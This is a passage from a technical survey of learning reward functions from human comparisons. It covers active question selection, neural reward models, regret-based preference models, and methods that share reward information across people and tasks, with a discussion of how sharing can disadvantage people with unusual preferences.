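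At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants watched the best behaviour under each learned reward function and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain. This is better evidence than a simulation, because the participants judged by their own preferences. However, the researchers had asked them to rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so they may have been unusually reliable.

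Information gain also outperformed volume removal with simulated users. Across 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks, it learned faster and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Letting the simulated users say "about equal" reduced errors further.

People can also give useful answers to questions chosen in batches. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions per task, chosen ten at a time by volume removal with successive elimination. The researchers judged that about 70 answers were enough to learn safe and sensible driving. The learned driving styles differed somewhat from person to person. The learned tosses also differed, because people aimed at different targets.

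### New scenes and neglected features

Even the best pair of clips can be uninformative if the robot has only ordinary clips to choose from. *CRED* creates its own clips by drawing many weight vectors from the posterior, keeping the ones that point in the most different directions, and planning the best trajectory for each. It then computes the information gain of every pair. An outer search repeats this in different environments, such as ones with other objects on a table or other road surfaces, and keeps the environment whose best pair has the highest information gain.

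For the delivery robot, one draw might put nearly all the weight on speed and another nearly all on quiet, which would produce trajectories about as different as A and B. But if the lobby route C is available, both draws lead to C and the robot has nothing to compare. If the robot imagines a building where the lobby is closed, the two draws lead to different routes again.

*CRED* reports tests with ten simulated users in three tasks, measuring the correlation between true and learned rewards. The final correlations were 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.906 for street navigation. A learner that showed only slight variations on its current best behaviour levelled off at around 0.6. Choosing environments at random was usually worse than searching for good ones, but in street navigation, random trajectories in random environments were competitive.

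A separate study with 25 people compared *CRED* with those two alternatives, using six questions per task for each method.

| Method | Median correlation, table task | Median correlation, navigation | Median ease of comparison (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Variations on the current best behaviour | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

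The difference between *CRED* and random environments was not statistically significant in the table task. The researchers also told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, and scored the learned reward against weights the researchers had set. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned preference in six answers, which is narrower than learning what people want. The 2019 study asked its participants about their own preferences.

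*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations, which often convey some features well and others badly. A manager who steers the robot to finish quickly may ignore noise. The demonstrations then seem to show that quiet hardly matters, and a learner that uses them as its prior wastes its first questions correcting that mistake.

Their method first sorts the features into well-demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant ones. It detects neglected features from how much they vary across the demonstrations, and uses a language model to identify those irrelevant to the task. It then summarises what the demonstrations revealed about the weights as a normal distribution, and edits this distribution so that well-demonstrated features keep their estimates, neglected ones get a flat prior, and irrelevant ones get a narrow prior around zero. Since most of the remaining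 uncertainty concerns the neglected features, the ordinary information-gain rule picks clips that differ in them. The robot can also tell the person which features are still uncertain and ask them to concentrate on those.

With simulated answers in two robot-arm tasks, the edited prior raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, in one setting after four questions. When only one feature was neglected, the explanations helped at first, but the results then got worse, because someone who judges only noise doesn't show how much speed they would give up for quiet.

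In the human study, 12 people answered ten questions per task with and without the edited prior and with and without explanations. The edited prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer having them, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves. The researchers gave the learner the correct list of neglected features, so the study does not account for errors in detecting them. Participants also worked towards assigned goals, as in the *CRED* study.

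Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with 12 people from an earlier study, who had corrected the robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on the same scale). Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, which was not a significant difference, and 20.1 against 22.7 when physical demand was left out. Comparing clips may therefore take about as much mental work as demonstrating.

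### Rewards computed by neural networks

All the methods so far assume a list of known features. Christiano and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2017 and had a neural network calculate the reward directly from what the learner observes, including game screens. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the answers as probable as possible under the logistic model. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the current reward estimate, and that policy generates new clips.

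Training needs a steady supply of new clips. When the simulated expert answered questions only at the start of training, the learner sometimes found behaviour that the answers had never covered. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

Human answers worked nearly as well as simulated ones. On all but one of eight simulated robot tasks, each with 700 human answers, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. They were more useful on the remaining task, where raters were told to prefer a four-legged robot that stood upright. On Atari games, 5,500 human answers gave results similar to or slightly worse than the same number of simulated answers. These comparisons are rough because each robot task had only one run with human answers, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the tasks. The researchers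 also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 of their own answers, given in less than an hour.

This method has no posterior to guide the choice of questions, so Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different random samples of the answers and picked clips on which their predictions differed. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. They also estimated that an Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and concluded that reducing the number of questions further would bring diminishing returns. That is reasonable for hired raters, but an office manager who has to train a robot personally may value their time more highly.

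Brown and colleagues' fast method from 2020 gives a posterior over the weights on the network's last layer of features. It samples from this posterior quickly, which would suit the information-gain formula because the formula needs many samples. However, their learner was given a simulated expert's ranking and did not choose any comparisons. The features are also fixed once the network is trained, so later answers cannot add a feature the network missed.

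Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep every layer adjustable but allow changes in only a few directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes the network's parameters θ as

θ = Az + θ\*

Here θ\* is the result of a short initial training run, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix A turns those numbers into changes to all the parameters. The learner can take the directions in A from the path the parameters followed during that run, or pick them at random. A normal distribution over 5,000 parameters would need a covariance matrix with 25 million entries, whereas one over z needs 40,000.

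After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates this distribution. It approximates the curved response model with a straight line near the current estimate, which makes Bayes' rule a short calculation. Each update uses only the latest answer, while the rival methods in the experiments retrained on all the answers so far.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 control tasks with 60 simulated answers each. It predicted held-out answers at least as well as four other Bayesian methods, and it ran about five times as fast as a set of separately trained networks. Of the three rules they tested for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random selection for all five methods. The other two, disagreement and the entropy of the answer, did not always help, which fits what Christiano and colleagues had found.

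However, better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the reward functions from all the methods performed similarly to each other and to policies trained on the true reward. When Zhou and Biyik used real answers from a crowd of human raters, no method predicted them well. They attributed this to differences between the raters, which a normal distribution cannot represent because it has only one peak.

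Most of these networks had two layers of 64 units. Language models are the best-known use of rewards learned from comparisons, and their reward models are far larger. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their method would work at that scale. Its advantage over random selection in control tasks is therefore only weak evidence that Bayesian selection would reduce the number of comparisons needed when people judge texts.

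### Do people add up the rewards in a clip?

Nearly all these methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge how good the decisions in the clip were. Their alternative uses regret, which is how much the clip's actions cost compared with acting optimally:

regret = Σ [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

The sum runs over the steps of the clip. V\*(s) is the best achievable value from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the optimal Q-value of action a in that state. The logistic formula then uses the difference between the two clips' regrets instead of the difference in their summed rewards.

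Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the lift, five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the lift, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model gives the manager a 50% chance of preferring either one. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot will now need nine steps in total instead of five. The regret model gives a 98% chance that the manager prefers the first clip, which is surely closer to the truth.

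Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared clips of a delivery vehicle in a grid of different road surfaces. The regret model predicted their answers better than summed reward did. Reward functions learned from those answers using the regret model also tended to produce better policies than those learned using summed reward.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while answers based on summed reward may not. Suppose a gamble wins or loses with equal probability, a loss is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. Someone who never errs and judges only outcomes will rank winning above declining and declining above losing, whether a win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth 11. Occasional errors would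 help, since their frequency shows how large the differences in reward are.

Errors don't help identify a constant added to the reward for every step, because the constant changes no comparison between clips of equal length. Adding 2, for example, changes the robot's reward per step from −1 to 1, so the robot does best by never reaching the lift. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing episodes of varying length from their tasks. Hejna and Sadigh, whose method learns Q-values and derives the rewards from them, add a penalty that keeps rewards close to zero. This makes the solution unique but not necessarily right. If every step has the same negative reward and people judge by summed reward, a reward of zero everywhere fits their answers perfectly but gives the robot no reason to reach the lift.

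The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar task. The delivery grid involved no chance, so the study could not show whether people still judge a good decision favourably when it turns out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is worded. The regret model also requires the repeated planning that learning from preferences had avoided, because V\* and Q\* change with every candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues use an approximation in their experiments.

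Summed reward can also work well even if people judge by regret. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the driving game Enduro, human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. The learner trained on their answers did better than a standard algorithm that was trained on the true score and had trouble discovering how to pass. A reward function that favours progress can explain such answers. In the lift example, it would give 0 for a step towards the lift and −2 for a step away. This is the original reward plus potential shaping, with V\* as the potential, so it ranks all policies correctly in the same building.

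This reward function can fail when the building changes. If someone locks the door on the short route, pushing against it still counts as a step towards the lift and earns 0, while a detour starts with steps that earn −2. The robot will therefore push against the door forever. Switching to the regret model does not rule out this reward function, because potential shaping leaves the regret of every clip unchanged. Limiting the reward to known features, such as the time taken, would rule it out.

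The two models predict the same preferences between whole policies. Along a complete run, the optimal values of the intermediate states cancel on average, so a policy's expected regret is the best achievable value minus the policy's own value. The policy with the higher value therefore has the lower regret, by the same margin. A learner that uses preferences over policies can therefore work without assuming which model describes how people judge.

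## Sharing reward information across tasks and people, 2012 to 2026

The hierarchical models of 2011 used what a robot had learned about some people or tasks to learn about others faster, but they learned only from demonstrations. Later researchers tried other ways of sharing this information and applied them to comparisons as well.

### Letting the data set the number of rewards

Choi and Kim's 2012 model is a Dirichlet process mixture, which adds groups of demonstrations as needed. Its prior covers every way of dividing the demonstrations into groups. After M demonstrations have been grouped, the next one joins an existing group of size n with prior probability n/(α + M) and starts a new group with probability α/(α + M). A larger α makes new groups more likely. With α = 1 and nine demonstrations in three equal groups, the next demonstration has a 30% chance of joining each group and a 10%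 chance of starting its own.

Their Metropolis-Hastings sampler alternates between two steps. In the first, it moves demonstrations to other groups and gives each new group a new reward function. In the second, it adjusts every group's reward function. Each sample contains a complete grouping and one reward function per group, so the method keeps a full posterior over both.

On a simulated motorway with three drivers and three demonstrations from each, policies learned by grouping demonstrations lost 0.35 on average compared with the drivers' own best policies, while policies learned from each demonstration separately lost 0.52. In a gridworld with three simulated experts, grouping had no advantage when there were too few demonstrations to determine which ones belonged together. Neither test included a single reward function for everyone, so both measure only the gain over no sharing.

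*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (Arora, Banerjee and Doshi, 2020) also infers the number of groups from the data, but it replaces the softmax policy with the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. This model makes the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Suppose the robot can reach the lift by three equally good routes, one that goes left and two that start with the same right turn and divide later. A softmax policy splits evenly at each fork, so it takes the left route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, however many forks it passes.

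The method's objective adds up the entropy of the trajectories within each group and subtracts the entropy of the groups' shares. Two equal groups have an entropy of 0.69 and a single group has zero, so the subtraction favours fewer groups. The method takes its flexible number of groups from the Dirichlet process, but it produces a single best grouping, with one set of weights per group, rather than a posterior.

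The test was based on a visit to an onion-packing shed, where workers either picked up and inspected single onions or rolled many over at once. A simulated robot arm demonstrated both techniques. Out of 12 blemished onions, the demonstrator removed 4 by inspecting and 8 by rolling. Policies learned with the new method removed 3 and 6, respectively, and those learned with Choi and Kim's method removed 2 and 5. The new method led by only one onion with each technique, but its loss in value was also lower at every number of demonstrations tried.

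According to Arora and colleagues, Gleave and Habryka assumed in 2018 that most tasks have reward functions close to a common mean, and pulled each estimated reward function towards that mean.

### Varied tasks for one person

A learner can combine reward information from one person's tasks without assuming anything about a population. If the manager's wishes stay the same while the work changes, each new task can rule out reward functions that fitted all the earlier ones. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a learner can identify the reward this way if it chooses the environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh extended the analysis to tasks the learner does not choose.

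In their protocol, the person has a hidden reward θ that applies to every task, such as courtesy towards pedestrians. Each task adds a known reward R, such as a bonus for parking the car, and the person wants θ + R to be high. The robot proposes a policy for the task. If the policy's total reward is within ε of the best policy's, the person accepts it. Otherwise the robot has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy. The person therefore has to give a yes-or-no judgement of each proposed policy as well as demonstrate.

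A learner that chooses the tasks can set up an environment where every state offers two actions, staying or moving to a reference state worth zero. Suppose the manager's hidden reward for the lift lobby is 0.3, in a range from −1 to 1. With no task reward the manager stays, so the hidden reward is at least 0. The learner then sets a task reward of −0.5 for the lobby and the manager leaves, so the hidden reward is at most 0.5. With a task reward of −0.25 the manager stays, so the hidden reward is between 0.25 and 0.5.

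These are in effect Regan and Boutilier's bound queries, answered through behaviour. One demonstration answers a query about every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough to learn all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the task rewards come in known units, the learner also finds the scale of the hidden reward, which it could not learn from error-free comparisons. Only a constant added to every state's reward remains unknown.

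People will rarely rearrange an office to help a robot learn, so its tasks are usually imposed. The learner then keeps an ellipsoid (an oval in any number of dimensions) that contains every reward vector still possible, and it acts on the reward at the centre. After a mistake, the demonstrated policy must be better than the learner's own under the true reward, but it is not better under the reward at the centre. The learner can therefore cut the ellipsoid through the centre, discard one half, and enclose the other in a new, smaller ellipsoid before the next task.

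With d unknown rewards or feature weights, each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d + 1))). The cuts never remove reward vectors very close to the true one, so the volume cannot shrink for ever. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

For ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes with two features and about 1,065 with ten. It holds for any number of tasks, even if an adversary picks them. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than some multiple of d log(1/ε). A learner that chooses its tasks needs only a multiple of log(1/ε) demonstrations, so the disadvantage of not choosing grows with the number of features. If the person demonstrates single runs instead of whole policies, the limit also grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

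A robot can make few mistakes without identifying the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the robot makes at most one mistake, because it can copy the demonstration afterwards. In an intermediate case, the robot cannot change the building but can choose the task rewards, and it can identify the hidden reward if the feature totals of the available policies vary in every direction. All of these theorems assume that the person never errs.

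### Starting from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use comparisons from earlier tasks to find a good starting point for a reward network. Let L(ψ, Dᵢ) measure how badly a network with parameters ψ fits the answers Dᵢ from task i. Their pretraining method, model-agnostic meta-learning, minimises

Σ L( ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ )

The first argument of L is the result of one small training step, of size α, on the answers from task i. The method therefore searches for parameters that fit a task well after brief training, even if they fit none of the tasks beforehand. If half the earlier tasks were to open a door and half to close it, a single compromise reward would be useless. But a network that already responds to the door's angle needs only a few answers to learn which direction is good.

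For a new task, the learner shows clips on which several copies of the network disagree. Each time it receives new answers, it returns to the pretrained parameters and trains on all the answers for the task so far. Continuing from the latest parameters gave worse results.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and tested the method on six new ones, with simulated answers. They allowed 200 answers for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into place. This was one-twentieth of the number that PEBBLE, a method that learns each task from scratch, had used. The robot succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks, whereas PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few answers.

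The reduction in comparisons applies only to the new task. Pretraining used 25 variations of each earlier task and 6,000 comparisons for each variation, for a total of 1.5 million simulated answers. This is practical when a program can generate the answers from known reward functions, but no group of office managers could supply that many.

Pretraining also worked with human answers. One expert trained the robot on four tasks, using 36 to 100 answers per task. Four other people each gave 48 answers to teach a simulated arm to reach a target, and all four got better results with pretraining than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall when a person's answers agreed with the task's true reward less than 75% of the time. In the two household tasks, pretraining also made the questions easier, probably because the robot soon started handling objects, which made the clips look different from each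 other.

The pretrained parameters correspond roughly to the mean of a hierarchical prior. The method has no equivalent of the prior's spread, so it cannot estimate how much a new task is likely to differ from the old ones.

### A hidden variable for each user

Researchers who train language models usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward function. Suppose 80% of managers value route A by 0.5 more than B, and the other 20% value B by 3 more than A. Averaged over everyone, B is worth 0.2 more. But under the logistic model with β = 1, about 51% of the pooled answers are "A", so a single reward function fitted to them ranks A first. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work finding that a weak majority preference can override serious harm to a minority in this way.

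Their method gives each user a hidden variable z, which is a short list of numbers. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's answers and produces a normal distribution q over z. A second network calculates the reward from z and the text or situation in question. Training maximises

E[ log P(answers | z) ] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's answers. The second penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the user's distribution from a prior p shared by all users. The encoder therefore gives an approximate posterior over z, but the networks are single estimates. As a result, the method measures uncertainty about which kind of user is answering, but not about what each kind wants.

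Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The pet test used up to four earlier answers per user, and the chatbot tests were designed for two to eight. The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted the preferred text.

| Test | Kinds of user | One shared reward | Hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 2 | 63% | 100% |
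| Pets, all pairs | 2 | 95% | 100% |
| Chatbot responses | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| Chatbot responses | 4 | 53% | 61% |

Among the chatbot users, for example, one kind always chose the more helpful response and another the more honest one. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so one shared reward did barely better than chance. The second row of the table suggests how much smaller the gain is when people agree on most questions. The test users were also the same kinds of people as the training users, so the encoder only had to recognise a familiar kind from a few answers.

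The posterior over z can also be used to choose questions. In a simulated robot task, choosing questions for their information gain about z led to the same performance with half as many answers.

### Mixtures of shared rewards

A simpler form of personal variable appears in the low-rank models that Bose and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2025. They write each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions:

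R(person) = c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + c_kR_k

Only the numbers c₁ to c_k differ between people. A table with a row for each person and a column for each outcome is "low-rank" when every row is a mixture of the same k rows.

Suppose the managers care about speed, quiet and sparing the carpets, and the robot has learned two shared rewards from its earlier managers. The "hurried" reward gives these features weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the "considerate" reward gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With a carpet score added to each route, the values are as follows.

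| Route | Speed, quiet, carpets | Value, hurried | Value, considerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2, 3 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| B | 3, 6, 5 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| D | 6, 3, 2 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| E | 2, 5, 4 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

A new manager's reward is the hurried one with share c and the considerate one with share 1 − c. The manager prefers B to A, so

3.5c + 5.1(1 − c) > 6.9c + 3.5(1 − c)

which gives c < 0.32. The manager also prefers D to E, which gives c > 0.22. Two error-free answers have placed the speed weight between 0.33 and 0.39, the quiet weight between 0.37 and 0.41 and the carpet weight between 0.24 and 0.26. A learner without the shared rewards would know much less. The same two answers would allow any quiet weight from 0.17 to 0.67.

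If the manager sometimes errs, the learner can keep a posterior over c, which takes very little computation because c is a single number. But with a posterior over c alone, the learner still treats the two shared rewards as certain.

Researchers who study human values use the same form, with each shared reward representing a named value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means but give it different weights. The learner estimates one reward function per value from comparisons, and then each person's weights from their behaviour. In the paper's example, a drive through the city takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, while the motorway takes 2.1 and 1.2. A driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel still prefers the slower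 motorway, because its weighted total is lower, at 5.4 against 5.6. Knowing how a person ranks their values is therefore not enough to predict their choices.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to groups. Members of a simulated society compare pairs of trajectories, judging which serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The learner estimates the shared rewards, sorts the members into clusters with one set of weights per cluster, and trains a policy for each cluster. During training, members also compare trajectories generated by the learner's own policies.

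The first society had 15 firefighters with five sets of weights on professionalism and on saving lives at all costs. The learner found four or five clusters and correctly predicted 96.8% of comparisons it had not seen, compared with 92.2% for the best rival method. The second society had 28 drivers with 14 sets of weights on reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The learner found four to six clusters and correctly predicted 90.8% of unseen comparisons, compared with 89.0% for the best rival method. The researchers did not report a comparison with a single shared reward.

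The initial data included 300 answers from each firefighter and 400 from each driver, far more than the two to eight in Poddar and colleagues' tests. But the result is easier to interpret, because each cluster's weights refer to named values. The shared rewards, weights and clusters are point estimates without a posterior.

### Who loses from sharing

The main objection to sharing is that it pulls reward estimates for unusual people and tasks towards the majority, as it did with the manager whose speed weight was 0.3. The clearest evidence of serious harm comes from Choi and Kim's motorway test, which included the 2011 clustering method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues with a maximum of three groups, the correct number. The method's average loss was 4.53, nearly nine times the loss of 0.52 without sharing. It found 2.2 groups on average, so it must often have grouped different drivers together,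 even though one of the three drivers liked to collide with other cars.

Setting a maximum of six groups reduced the loss to 0.89. Choi and Kim blame the clustering algorithm for getting stuck at poor solutions. Their method also shares reward information, and it did better than no sharing. So wrong groupings caused the damage, and a better search can largely prevent them.

Even the better search makes mistakes. When Choi and Kim applied their model to four styles of playing a Mario video game, the model put one of the coin collector's three runs in the expert player's group. The coin collector avoided killing enemies, and the reward for a kill was −0.81 in that player's main group but +1.00 in the expert's. A learner given only the misplaced run would have inferred the opposite preference. In a few of Arora and colleagues' runs, the learner treated the two ways of sorting onions as one.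 Their method favors fewer groups, which makes this error more likely.

A large population can also make it harder to recognise a new kind of person. With α = 1, the prior probability that the next demonstration starts its own group is 10% after nine demonstrations but 1% after 99, so an unusual person who arrives later has to provide more evidence to get a separate reward function. This is appropriate if new kinds of people become rarer as the population grows, but not otherwise.

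Pretraining can also make an unusual task harder to learn. Hejna and Sadigh report that it sometimes restricted the learned reward too much, as when the expert taught the robot to close a door. The robot could do this by slamming its arm into the door, but the earlier tasks had favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

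Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Poddar and colleagues' method can give every user almost the same distribution over the hidden variable z, which brings the penalty in the training objective close to zero. If the reward network can already predict many answers from the text alone, it learns to ignore z, and everyone gets the same reward function again. Minority preferences are then lost, although the system still appears to be personalised.

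This happened on chatbot data with two and with four kinds of user. Poddar and colleagues had found that their two kinds of user formed separate clusters on similar data, so the benefit seems to depend on the details of the model and its training. In the simple pet test, a language model with 3 billion parameters separated the users, but one with 8 billion did not.

Kim and Kim detect the failure by reversing all of a user's answers and running the encoder again. The mean of z should change sign while its variance stays the same, but if the method has failed, the mean doesn't change either. They also train the encoder to respond correctly to reversed answers, and report that this reduces the problem and improves predictions. The check is also useful by itself because it requires no new answers.

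Low-rank models can permanently harm a person with unusual preferences. Suppose a manager has just paid for new carpets and has weights of 0.1 for speed, 0.1 for quiet and 0.8 for carpets. No mixture of the hurried and considerate rewards gives carpets a weight above 0.3. Route F has totals of (4, 7, 2) for speed, quiet and carpets, and route G has (3, 2, 7). F scores higher under both shared rewards, and therefore under every mixture of them, but G is worth 3.4 more to this manager. The robot will take F however often the manager answers "G", because its response model can only treat those answers as mistakes. A hierarchical prior, by contrast, has less influence as a person gives more answers. To correct the low-rank model, the robot would have to add a third shared reward or a separate correction for each person.

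Choi and Kim's model is the only one of these that explicitly allows for a new person who is unlike any earlier one. Its full posterior can also show whether a person's group is uncertain, and the robot could then ask another question before acting. Methods that make single estimates would need a separate check, such as testing how well the shared reward predicts a few of the person's own answers.

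It is not yet known how much harm sharing reward information does to real people. The large tests used simulated users, usually of the same kinds in training and testing, and reported averages, which can hide poor results for a few people. The 90.8% for the 28 drivers, for example, could mean that the learner predicted 26 of them correctly 94% of the time and did no better than chance for the other two.
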